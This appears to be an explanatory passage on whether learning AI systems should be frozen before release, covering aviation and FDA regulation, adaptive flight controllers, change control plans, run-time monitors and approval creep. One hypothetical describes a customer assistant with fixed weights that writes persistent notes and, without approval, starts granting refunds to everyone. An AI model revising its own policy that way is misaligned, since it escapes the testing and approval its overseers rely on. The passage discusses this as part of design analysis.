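Repeatability means that the same inputs produce the same result, which matters most after an accident. With a frozen system, investigators can reproduce the mistake by feeding in the recorded inputs, provided that the system doesn't make random choices. With a learning system, they also need its exact state at the time. Guillaume Soudain, in *EASA Concept Paper* (Issue 02, 2024), already asks for data recording that will support investigations of accidents involving AI. For a learning system, it would be possible, at extra expense, to also record either its weights at the moment of the accident or an earlier copy of them and every input since.

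Of the three habits, configuration control is the strongest reason for freezing a system before release, because it requires someone to approve each version and people cannot do that as fast as the system changes. Repeatability is a weaker reason, since money and storage can largely solve that problem, and freezing does nothing to restore traceability.

### What aviation authorities exclude

The FAA bases its approach on a distinction between "learned" AI, which is trained before release and stays static in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It avoids the more common terms "off-line" and "on-line" learning because readers might think they refer to the internet. It considers the designer's direct control over the algorithm to be the characteristic that matters for safety, because aviation rules depend on designers taking responsibility for their designs.

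For learned AI, the designer can supply evidence about the version that will fly. One example is ACAS X, the newer collision avoidance standard, whose developers replaced the older scenario-based design with risk models produced by machine learning. For learning AI, the FAA accepts that it is "not possible to qualify each version", and concludes that the evidence would have to be about the learning itself. It adds that such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or recurrent certification.

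The FAA wants pilots to have a solid understanding of a system's modes, its operation and the ways it can malfunction. It gives this as another reason to treat AI that is frozen before release separately from AI that keeps learning in use. A system that keeps learning may change after a pilot has trained on it.

The FAA does not forbid learning AI in principle. It considers methods for assuring such systems a lower priority and wants further research before starting focused work on them. In 2024 it expected the subject to remain in the discovery stage for more than three years, but thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. Its timetable of planned training, policies, standards and research has no item specifically for learning AI.

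The European guidance is stricter. Soudain's paper covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning. EASA also restricts frozen models according to how much harm a function's failure could do, which aviation engineers grade from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). It said it would at first accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below in aircraft systems, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Under this guidance, a developer therefore can't use even a frozen network for a function whose failure might destroy the aircraft.

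In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI (AINonline, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal's detailed specifications would apply the trustworthiness requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to a blog post by the company 120magl, the proposal's exclusions include online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, which would be consistent with Soudain's paper. A second proposal, dated to 2026 in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, is meant to apply this general framework in the rules for each area of aviation.

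A draft third issue of EASA's concept paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Neither addition requires a system to keep learning in service. A program can learn by trial and error in a simulator, and its developers can then freeze it and submit it for approval like any other model.

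Industry is taking the same approach. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been writing a standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. Its members described the draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), at an FAA meeting in August 2025. The first issue would cover only models that do not adapt in service and that learned from labelled examples, at level C or below. The committee says this restriction "limits risk by preventing online learning". The committee also treats a deployed model as software that either qualifies or does not, which makes sense only if the model stays the same after that decision.

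Even this restricted standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a gap analysis for reinforcement learning by mid-2027.

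Aviation's caution is good evidence that regulators have no accepted way to vouch for a system that learns in service, but much weaker evidence that such systems are dangerous. The FAA bases its low priority on the difficulty of the task and the need for research, and does not cite accidents. *Testing Autonomous Systems* shows how the danger of a system can be a separate question from whether regulators can vouch for it. It quotes a recommendation to keep self-learning systems away from safety-critical functions until there is enough certainty about them, but predicts that autonomous systems in sufficiently complex surroundings will have to learn during normal operation.

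### Two experimental aircraft

Aircraft flew with adaptive controllers long before regulators wrote this guidance. The best-known accident involving one happened on 15 November 1967, when the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up on its 65th flight and killed its pilot, Michael Adams.

This X-15 had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The aircraft flew from dense air to the edge of space and back, and no single controller setting suits both. In thin air a controller has to move the control surfaces a long way to correct an error, but in dense air the same movement would be violent. The MH-96 raised its gains, the strength of its responses, until it detected a slight oscillation in the controls, and then held the gains near that limit.

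During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading near its peak altitude of about 266,000 feet and entered a spin at roughly five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a steep dive. The controller then began to oscillate in pitch, which kept it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The oscillations became so severe that the aircraft broke apart.

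NASA's accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance as a contributing factor. The controller played a larger part in what followed, because its oscillation destroyed the aircraft after it had left the spin. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) used simulation to compare the MH-96 with a more recent adaptive controller, whose rule for changing the gains comes from a mathematical analysis of stability. They argued that the newer kind would have coped better. They blame the way the MH-96 adapted and do not conclude that aircraft should never use adaptive control.

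The MH-96 did not learn in the sense at issue here. Its designers had fixed the rule for changing the gains, and it did not learn from one flight to the next. It resembled the web shop's rule that adds a server when the load is high. The accident therefore doesn't show that learning in use is dangerous. It does show that a fixed rule can drive a system into a state that 64 earlier flights had not tested, which counts against the view that freezing the design is enough.

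NASA's later flights with a modified F-15 are more relevant to the dispute, because the controller's neural networks learned during flight. The controller calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and the networks added corrections based on the difference between that response and the actual one. To test the networks, engineers simulated a failure in which one of the two horizontal tail surfaces stuck in place. Pulling the nose up then also makes the aircraft roll, because only one side of the tail moves.

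*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the adaptation. With the adaptation, pitch response generally improved, but pilots also encountered a tendency towards roll oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and reinforce each other.

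Both sides can cite this result. A stuck tail surface leaves no time for an approved release, and the networks did recover some of the lost control. But they also introduced a new problem, which is what safety engineers fear from an untested change. The flights provide little evidence about learning over months or years, because the networks adapted within a flight to a failure the engineers had chosen, in a research aircraft with expert pilots. The comparison also did not include a frozen controller with settings prepared in advance for a stuck tail, so it does not show how much of the benefit required learning in the air.

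### Updates to a frozen system

Frozen products still need updates to correct mistakes and to keep up with the changes that advocates of lifelong learning describe. Advocates of freezing say they object only to changes that reach users before anyone has approved them. Under the FAA's approach, a designer may record data while the system is in service, use the data to train the model further and release an updated version, as long as each new version goes through safety assurance.

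This reply is consistent with the argument about versions, which applies equally to changes made by people. Its drawback is that the predictor's training data goes out of date. Suppose the web shop's developers retrain the predictor every three months and take two weeks to test each version. The newest training data will be two weeks old on the day of release and about three and a half months old just before the next release. If a competitor closes between releases, the shop will have to manage with a predictor trained on data from before the closure.

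More frequent releases would shorten the delay, but the FAA points out that the time needed for assurance limits how often a designer can update a system. It therefore wants methods that require checking in proportion to the revision. Medical device regulators have gone further and let manufacturers agree on some later changes with them in advance. Periodic release works best where the environment changes slowly compared with the time it takes to approve a version, and where someone is watching closely enough to notice when it changes.

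### What "frozen" has to cover

A harder objection comes from systems that keep the same weights but store what they learn, like the planners that Li and colleagues describe. Suppose the web shop adds a customer assistant built on a language model whose weights never change. In March the assistant notes that one supplier's parcels often arrive late and that a refund satisfied the customer. By June it is offering refunds to everyone who orders from that supplier. Its weights are still the same, but the tests from February no longer describe what it does.

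The X-15 had a simple version of this problem because its rule stayed fixed while its gains changed. The assistant's changing part lasts longer and can contain almost anything someone can write down.

In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) separates who makes a decision from who may change how it is made. A learned component may make millions of decisions a day yet have no authority to revise itself, because people install and maintain it. Tan also distinguishes a single action, which is over once the system has taken it, from the policy that generates later actions. The policy includes trained weights, thresholds and other settings.

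By that test, the assistant's note about refunds is part of its policy, because it continues to affect how the assistant treats later customers. If the assistant can write such notes without approval, it has the authority to revise itself, so the system isn't frozen even though its developers have frozen the weights.

Freezing everything the system stores would be too strict. The shop's stock levels also persist from day to day and affect what the assistant tells people, but nobody wants a person to approve each sale before the number goes down. Developers can specify in advance what values a stock level may take and what effect it should have, and can test the assistant at zero, one and 10,000. They can't do the same for free text, which might contain a harmless fact about parcels or a new instruction. Tan notes that the line between code and data is a design choice, since the same threshold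 can sit in a settings file or inside the program. A developer could therefore satisfy a rule that covers only code and weights by moving the changeable part somewhere else.

A workable freeze has to cover everything that persists between uses and can change the system's responses in untested ways. For the assistant, that means the weights, the program, the standing instructions, the list of permitted tools and its notes. If an outside company supplies the model, the shop also needs to stay on one version, or the weights may change without the shop's developers doing anything.

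The developers could still let the assistant keep some kinds of memory. They could limit its memory to entries with a fixed form and a tested range, such as a customer's delivery address. They could have a person review new notes before the assistant relies on them, which would make each batch of notes a small release. Or they could erase the notes every midnight, so the assistant starts each morning as the version they approved. Erasure limits how far the assistant can drift, but a note written at nine in the morning can still affect every customer for the rest of the day.

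## The case for learning within limits approved in advance

The web shop's developers let the assistant learn, but they erase its notes every midnight. They never read most of the notes, because they approved the time limit instead. People who hold the middle position in this dispute would treat learning in general this way. They want humans to approve a kind of change and the checks each change must pass, rather than every resulting version.

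Online learning produces 13,000 versions of the shop's predictor in three months, far too many for anyone to examine, but a person can examine one rule that covers them all. The rule might let the predictor adjust its weights to new traffic data, as long as it never requests fewer than four servers and each version passes the 500 original tests before it goes into service. Such a rule is meant to give advocates of freezing the predictor a reason, in advance, to trust the changed versions.

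The people who write such a rule have to foresee the kind of change, but not the event that makes it necessary. No one at the shop predicted that a competitor would close, yet a rule that allows retraining on recent traffic covers the closure. The rule would not cover a change to the half-second goal.

Much of the argument has taken place in medicine. In 2019, Babic and colleagues argued against locking, or freezing, medical algorithms. They asked whether a regulator who finds an algorithm safe and effective should authorise only that version or allow one that can learn and adapt to new conditions. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, which quotes them, calls this the update problem. Regulators who approve a learning system may expose patients to risks that develop after approval, but if they approve only locked systems, patients lose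 much of what machine learning could offer them. A locked algorithm's accuracy can still change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients.

### What a change plan contains

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledged that it had not designed its traditional approach for AI that adapts (*Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*). In response, it lets manufacturers choose to include a "predetermined change control plan" in their application to sell a device. If the agency authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022, according to the agency's 2024 guidance, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics (*2024 FDA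 Guidance*, 2024).

The plan has three parts. In the first, the manufacturer describes a limited number of specific changes and gives a reason for each. The manufacturer also states whether people or software will make the changes, how often, and whether the changes will be the same on every copy of the device or differ between hospitals.

The second part is a protocol that explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model, and they must set the pass marks beforehand. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

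In the third part, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The FDA also suggests a table that links every planned change to the methods for making and testing it. The table restores some of the traceability that machine learning removes, because engineers can trace a change to the test meant to catch its faults.

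FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives a hypothetical example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor looks at the tissue. Its plan lets the manufacturer speed up detection by retraining, as long as sensitivity (the share of real cases that the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves alone) stay above a set level. A retrained version processes images 20 per cent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. This requires a new application, because the plan does not mention doses and the change could affect safety.

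A plan can't include changes that take the device outside its intended use. The FDA also believes it could not assess most changes to a device's indications (broadly, the condition and the patients it is for) in advance. It may accept a narrower change, such as adding a claim about a particular group within the original patient population after the manufacturer retrains the model on more data from that group.

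The manufacturer also generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan itself. A device with a change plan can improve within its limits but can't move them, whereas the self-evolving systems that Weyns and Andersson propose would extend their own operational domain. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the agency would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek an injunction.

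The FDA reissued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 and kept the three parts. In a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

### Whether a plan can cover continuous learning

On paper, the 2024 guidance covers both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which it equates with continuous learning. Nicholas Petrick of the FDA said at the webinar that the guidance generally applies to devices that learn continuously. A plan may provide for updates once a year, continuously, or anything in between. For automatic updates, the agency suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" and discuss the plan with its staff before applying.

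The rest of the guidance suits occasional updates much better than frequent ones. The manufacturer needs test data that is new to the model, often with clinicians' judgements as the correct answers. It has to record each change and keep the labelling in line with the version in use. Devices that must carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version. A company can do all this four times a year, but to do it every ten minutes it would have to automate every step, including the supply of correct answers. The webinar's worked example was a retraining by the manufacturer, and the staff named no authorised device that learns continuously.

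Which side of the dispute a plan falls on depends on whether updates are manual or automatic. With manual updates, a person still approves each version, but at the manufacturer instead of the regulator. The device is then a frozen system with more frequent releases, and advocates of freezing have little reason to object. The device learns within limits approved in advance, without anyone approving each version, only if updates are automatic.

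Other regulators set different limits. When *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* appeared, China's regulator did not let medical devices learn in use and required identical inputs to produce identical results. Manufacturers normally had to submit any change to the algorithm for review. If they had only added training data, they had to submit the new version when its performance differed significantly, for better or worse, from that of the last registered version. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, the European Union's AI Act distinguishes changes that the provider determined in advance from substantial modifications.

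### Monitors and trusted fallbacks

A change plan limits what may enter service. Engineers can also let the learner change freely but limit what it can do by adding a run-time monitor, a separate component that watches the system and intervenes when it is about to break a stated limit. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control to a simpler component that people already trust.

In the web shop, the learned predictor would normally choose the number of servers. The monitor would check the response times and, if they approached half a second, hand control to the developers' old fixed rule for adding servers. People would have to test the monitor, the handover and the old rule. Because none of these learns, the test results would remain valid however often the predictor changed. This arrangement therefore avoids the problem of versions for any limit that the monitor can enforce.

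It works only if the handover comes early enough for the fallback to succeed. The old rule adds at most one server every five minutes, and each server handles 200 requests a second, so the rule can keep up with traffic that grows by at most 40 requests a second each minute. If traffic grows by 100 requests a second each minute, the shop will fail even though the trusted rule is in charge. A cruder fallback would be safer. It could rent 20 servers at once, enough for 4,000 requests a second, and keep them until an operator arrived. This would waste money, but a fallback doesn't need to be efficient if the shop seldom uses it.

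Not every system has a safe fallback. On NASA's F-15, handing control back to the ordinary controller would have stopped any oscillation the neural networks caused, but it would also have removed their help with the stuck tail surface.

A monitor must also be able to measure the quantity being limited soon enough to step in. Response times are available within a second, but other outcomes take much longer. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, describe a blood test for cancer that its developers judge by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. No monitor can step in when such a test misses a case, because nobody knows about the mistake yet. The right answer may never become available, since the test result affects what patients and doctors do next. For systems like this, people have to rely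 on studies of each version, as a change plan requires.

### Adaptation cool-down

Both of these limits can stay the same for as long as the system is in use. *The scenario coevolution paradigm* (Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2020) is mainly about tests that develop along with the system, but it also proposes limits that tighten as the system moves from the laboratory to the customer, an approach it calls adaptation cool-down. Training in the laboratory is allowed to change the system drastically. Adaptation should change it less during installation at the customer's site, and less still during operation. If the system needs a more drastic change than its current stage allows, a human supervisor should usually become involved first.

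The web shop's developers might let training redesign the predictor completely before release. For the first month after the shop opened a branch in a new country, the predictor could adjust all its weights to local traffic. After that, it would need an operator's consent to change its forecasts by more than 10 per cent.

Gabor and colleagues want to make it hard for accidents, or the system's own learning, to undo decisions that the developers judged to be right. They also expect each copy of a system to need less change as it learns its own surroundings, because developers prepare the system for many possible situations and any one copy will meet only a fraction of them. If a copy still needs drastic changes, the developers probably described the problem wrongly.

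This is reasonable for a system that is settling in, but not for one that faces drift. A branch may lose a competitor in its fifth year, and the chemical sensors in Gheibi and Weyns's gas plant kept deteriorating for as long as the plant used them. Under a cool-down, such systems would need human approval more and more often, until people were approving every important change, much as they do with a frozen system. That may be the right outcome, but the paper gives no rule for how much change to allow at each stage, so engineers would have to judge how quickly to tighten the limits.

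A limit on the size of each change also doesn't limit the total change. Suppose the shop keeps ten spare servers for emergencies, and learning may reduce this reserve by up to 10 per cent a month. After a year, the reserve could fall to 28 per cent of its original size, or about three servers, without any operator having to consent.

### Approval creep

The same problem is the main objection to approving changes in advance. Suppose a rule allows each version to be worse than the last by a margin d. After n approvals, it allows a total loss of

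n × d

Feng and colleagues mention ContaCT, a product that detected 87 per cent of blocked arteries in brain scans in its manufacturer's evaluation. If a regulator let each new version detect one percentage point fewer than the last, ten approvals could reduce this to 77 per cent. Every version would have passed its check, but doctors would get no alert for ten more of every hundred patients with a blockage.

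A regulator could set d at zero, but this would block useful changes, such as a version that finds many more blockages but raises slightly more false alarms. Feng and colleagues therefore call a version acceptable if it is within the margin on every measure and better on at least one. Even this stricter rule allows creep. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity. With a margin of 5 points, both updates are acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

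Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it happens when they test each new drug against the last one that proved "not much worse" than its own predecessor. Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater for software, because a company can change a program quickly and cheaply. The company may also have poor reasons to change it. Manufacturers have made pointless changes to medical products to extend patents, to sell an old product as new, or to make comparison harder for competitors.

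Chance adds a second problem, which would remain even if d were zero. Tests use a limited number of patients, so an unacceptable version sometimes passes. If the chance of this is 5 per cent in each test, and a manufacturer submits 20 unacceptable versions to independent tests, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 per cent. The manufacturer need not be dishonest for this to happen. It may only be persistent.

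### Fixed references and error budgets

The simplest remedy for creep is to compare every new version with the original, so that the total loss can never exceed d, however many versions are approved. China's regulator used a fixed reference of this kind, the last registered version. But a fixed reference does not protect improvements. If a device starts at 70 per cent sensitivity and updates raise it to 80, a rule with a margin of five points would let a later version fall to 65.

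Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new version with every version approved so far. The device can then never fall more than d below its best level on any measure, provided the test results are correct. The main part of the FDA's guidance recommends comparisons with only the original and the latest version. In the example, a device whose plan allowed a five-point margin could go from 80 to 75, then to 70 and 65, and pass both comparisons each time. In an appendix, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version". If reviewers insist on comparisons with all of the earlier versions, the FDA will be requiring what Feng and colleagues propose.

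American law also limits how far changes can accumulate from one product to the next. A manufacturer can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. It can use a modified version for the comparison only if the agency has cleared that version in a later application.

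To limit chance errors, Feng and colleagues give the approval process an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and the total used within a given period may not exceed a set amount. If 20 tests share a budget of 20 per cent equally, each may have only a 1 per cent chance of passing an unacceptable version, and the chance of at least one wrong approval drops from 64 to about 18 per cent. Once a test falls outside the period, its share becomes available again. Otherwise the budget would run out and the manufacturer could hardly ever get another update approved. In a second version of the scheme, a manufacturer also gains more budget by showing that a new model is clearly superior.

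The researchers compared these policies in four simulations, running each 50 times with a margin of five percentage points. In the first, every proposal was slightly worse overall than the version in use. In the second, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The third imitated a manufacturer that keeps retraining the same model on a growing dataset, and in the fourth every proposal was a large improvement. The table gives sensitivity in per cent, at the end of the first two simulations and averaged over the full length of each of the other two. The results for specificity were similar.

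| Approval policy | Steady decline (final) | Ups and downs (final) | Growing data (average) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Compare with all approved versions, within an error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |

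In the first simulation, the policy that compared each update with the latest version allowed creep, and sensitivity fell by seven points over about nine updates. In the second, the original model was so poor that almost any update could beat it, and the policy that compared updates with the original approved more than 40, many of them bad. Only the policy with the error budget avoided both failures.

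The last two columns show the loss in sensitivity from using the error budget. With growing data, a manufacturer that released every update without a test had an average sensitivity almost ten points higher than one that used the error budget. By the end, the two were nearly equal, at 95.8 and 95.2 per cent. The error budget therefore permanently blocked few improvements, but it made patients wait for them. When every proposal was a large improvement, the delay lowered average sensitivity by about four points. Both losses were smaller than the loss from never updating, which left average sensitivity 25 points below the error-budget policy in the third simulation and 7 points below it in the fourth.

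These results support approved limits over a permanent freeze, but they are a weaker argument against the periodic releases that most advocates of freezing accept. They also don't show how common creep is. The researchers designed the first two simulations to provoke it, and comparison with the latest version did well in the other three columns. To know the real risk, a regulator would need a record of the updates that manufacturers propose.

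The most serious limitation is that the guarantee behind the error budget assumes that patients and data stay much the same. The guarantee roughly held in a simulation where the accuracy of all versions rose and fell together, because the better version stayed better. In another simulation, their accuracy rose and fell at different times. Each proposed version was worse on average than the current one but looked better at certain moments, and the policy sometimes approved one at such a moment. Average sensitivity under the policy was 68.7 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for a device that never changed.

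This weakens the middle position under changing conditions, where advocates of lifelong learning most need it. Those conditions make learning in use attractive, but they also make past test results a poor guide to which version will be better next month. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using their method. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder problem of controlling errors while the data shift.

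Feng and colleagues found that, even in stable conditions, they could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that the process perhaps should not be fully automatic. Human experts could examine the device thoroughly every couple of years, and the manufacturer could use automatic approvals in between.

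## The case for tests and safety evidence that change with the system

The approval rules that Feng and colleagues simulated sometimes let a worse version through when accuracy rose and fell over time. Advocates of a fourth position think all fixed checks will have this kind of problem. They argue that evidence from before release goes out of date if a system and its surroundings keep changing, so engineers should keep checking the system, and adapting the checks, for as long as it is in use. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) make the broadest claim in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, that every step of testing must become self-adaptive because the system's behaviour might otherwise escape the usual kinds of quality assurance.

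A more modest version leaves the requirements exactly as people wrote them. Software then recalculates, from live data, whether the system still meets them.

### Repeating the proof with live data

To show before release that S, D ⊨ R, engineers have to base D, the assumptions about the surroundings, on estimates. In run-time verification, the running system replaces those estimates with measurements and checks again whether R follows. Calinescu and colleagues think self-adaptive software needs this in addition to checks before release.

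Ghezzi's *On the use of quantitative models for open-world software* works through the example of an online shop that depends on services run by other companies. The shop classes its customers as big or small spenders. It requires that more than 80 per cent of visits succeed, that fewer than 6 per cent of logins fail, and that the probability of express shipping failing for a big spender stay below 0.035.

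To check these, the developers draw the shop as a Markov chain, a diagram of states (such as "logged in" or "express shipping") connected by arrows. Each arrow gives the probability that a customer in one state moves to the next. The developers assume that this probability depends only on the customer's current state. A program called a model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to a failure. With the developers' estimates, the result for big spenders and express shipping is 0.031, just inside the limit.

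Calinescu and colleagues show the arithmetic for a simpler system, a medical service that analyses patients' data and sometimes has to raise an alarm. The probability that an alarm fails after an analysis is

(1 − y) × 0.12 × x

Here y is the failure rate of the analysis service, x is the failure rate of the alarm service, and 0.12 is the share of analyses that call for an alarm. With y = 0.0015 and x = 0.04, the probability is 0.0048, which is below the limit of 0.005. If x rises to 0.042, the requirement fails. Engineers can derive such a formula once, before release, and the running system only has to insert the latest values.

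Those values come from Bayesian updating, which Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues applied to models of this kind in *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* (2009). It combines the developers' estimate with what has happened since. In its simplest form,

new estimate = (c × p + k) ÷ (c + n)

where p is the developers' estimate, c is the number of observations they think it is worth, and k is the number of failures in n live observations. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the developers expect 3 per cent of express shipments to fail and give this estimate the weight of 100 shipments. If 6 of the next 50 fail, the new estimate is (3 + 6) ÷ 150, or 6 per cent. The live failure rate was 12 per cent, but the estimate moves only part of the way because those 50 shipments might have been unlucky.

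In Ghezzi's example, live data raise the estimated failure probability to 0.067, and a new check shows that the shop no longer meets its 0.035 limit. He then supposes that all the new data came from small spenders. No big spender has had a problem yet, but the requirement about big spenders already fails in the model because both groups depend on the same shipping service. Ghezzi calls this failure prediction. If big spenders had already suffered the failures, he would call it failure detection. A prediction gives the shop or its developers a chance to change carriers before the customers the shop most wants to keep are affected.

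This partly meets the safety engineers' objection, since it produces evidence about the system in service under today's conditions. But live data correct only the numbers on the arrows, not the arrows themselves. If the carrier handles expensive parcels separately, small spenders' shipments are no evidence about big spenders' shipments, and the prediction will be wrong however much data the shop collects.

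The updating rule can also be slow. Suppose a carrier has had a failure rate of 3 per cent over 10,000 shipments and its rate suddenly rises to 12 per cent. The estimate will not pass 3.5 per cent until after about 590 more shipments, about 70 of which will have failed. Giving old data less weight would speed this up but cause more false alarms. Ghezzi lists detecting sudden changes as an unsolved problem. Epifani and colleagues tested their method in numerical simulations, and Calinescu and colleagues found the computing overhead acceptable for small and medium-sized systems.

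### Tests that develop alongside the system

Run-time verification makes the same checks on the shop for as long as it runs. In *Adaptive Tests for Adaptive Systems*, Eberhardinger, Seebach and colleagues propose choosing tests according to the system's state. Their example is a news site that adds servers when it is busy and switches to plain text when it has no more to add. A fixed test script suits such a site poorly, because one test may cause the site to add servers and so change the conditions for the next test.

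Their test software keeps a run-time model of the site and simulates its readers. When the model shows that few servers are left, the software makes one of them stop handling requests. A planner picks the server, for instance the one whose failure should produce behaviour least like anything in earlier tests. Engineers still have to write the reader model, the faults, the conditions that trigger them and the planner's goals. The researchers built a small version on a single computer and left a larger evaluation for later.

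Gabor and colleagues want software to invent the tests as well. In scenario coevolution, a system and its collection of tests develop in parallel, and the search for new tests concentrates on cases the system finds difficult. They define the method mathematically, starting with four terms:

- A **system**, S, is a relation between the situations it can meet and what it does in them.
- An **environment**, E, is another system that S interacts with. The combination is S ⊗ E.
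- A **goal**, γ, is a statement that is either true or false of the combination. If it is true, S ⊗ E ⊨ γ.
- **Fitness**, φ(S ⊗ E), is a score for how well the combination performs.

For the web shop in the earlier sections, the goal could be that every page appears within half a second, and the fitness could be the average response time.

A new version of a system is at least as adaptive as the old one if it achieves every goal the old one achieved, in all the same environments, with fitness at least as good in each. An adaptation sequence is a series of versions in which each is at least as adaptive as those before it. Both human developers and learning algorithms can produce such a sequence.

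This standard is very demanding. If the shop's predictor improves on 499 past days and does slightly worse on one, it has broken the sequence. Neural networks tend to forget, so ordinary online learning will often break it. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers count changes as adaptation even when they reduce what a system can do. They assume that a system can always go back to an earlier configuration. They also concede that comparing two complex systems in every environment may be infeasible, so engineers have to settle for a sample of environments.

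The sample consists of scenarios, each of which records a situation, the system's behaviour in it, whether the system achieved its goal, and its fitness. Some scenarios come from written requirements, and others from the behaviour of an earlier version that people trusted. If the system does something unexpectedly well, developers can turn that into a scenario too, so that later versions keep the ability.

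A new suite of scenarios is at least as hard as the old one if every old scenario has a counterpart in the new suite that requires at least the same fitness. If the old scenario required the system to achieve its goal, the counterpart must too. As the system improves, each new suite should be at least as hard as the last, which would prevent approval creep. If version 12 of the shop's predictor kept response times to 0.3 seconds on a busy Friday, the suite for version 13 can require the same, even though the original requirement allowed half a second.

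The formal definition is incomplete, however, because it compares the results that two scenarios require but not the situations they describe. A suite could therefore count as harder because it demanded excellent results in easy situations. Gabor and colleagues' illustration compares suites that cover the same situations, and anyone using the definition would have to add that condition.

### The factory robot

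They apply these definitions to a simulated robot on a factory floor of 7 by 8 squares. Five workstations, of three types, stand in fixed places. The robot's goal is to finish five items by taking each one to between one and three types of workstation in a set order. It can move one square at a time, pick an item up or put it down. Only the positions of four obstacles vary, so an environment is a layout of obstacles. The obstacles can stand on any of 50 squares, which gives 230,300 layouts.

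Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain*, trained the robot's controller in a repeating cycle:

1. The program generates a set of random layouts and leaves out any that are impossible to solve.
2. The controller practises on them by reinforcement learning.
3. An evolutionary algorithm runs the best controller so far on the layouts and keeps those where it earns the least reward. It combines and alters these, and adds a few random ones, over several generations.
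4. The controller practises on the new layouts, and the cycle starts again.

They compared this with ordinary training on random layouts. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, and they measured progress by running each controller on 1,000 random layouts. The controller trained on evolved layouts earned a higher average score and finished all five items in a larger share of the tests. The advantage remained when they counted the computing time used by the evolution.

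The test layouts were random, so the result shows that the controller got better at more than strange cases. Gabor and colleagues call this the "exam effect", meaning that a controller that can solve hard layouts can generally solve easy ones too. They also found that evolved layouts exposed a controller's weaknesses better than random ones did, however the controller had learned. That finding matters more for assurance, because a better way to train a robot doesn't necessarily help anyone decide whether to trust it.

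All of this learning took place before release, so an advocate of freezing could use scenario coevolution in the laboratory, then freeze the best controller and ship it. Gabor and colleagues want the tests to accompany the system into use, but the experiment did not test whether scenarios that evolve alongside a robot in service would catch a harmful change in time. The simulator could also produce every situation the factory allowed, and they note that an accurate simulator is usually difficult or expensive to build for real applications. The factory is so small that a computer could run a finished controller through all 230,300 layouts. It therefore does not pose the problem the method is meant to solve, which is having too many situations to test.

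### Assurance cases that stay up to date

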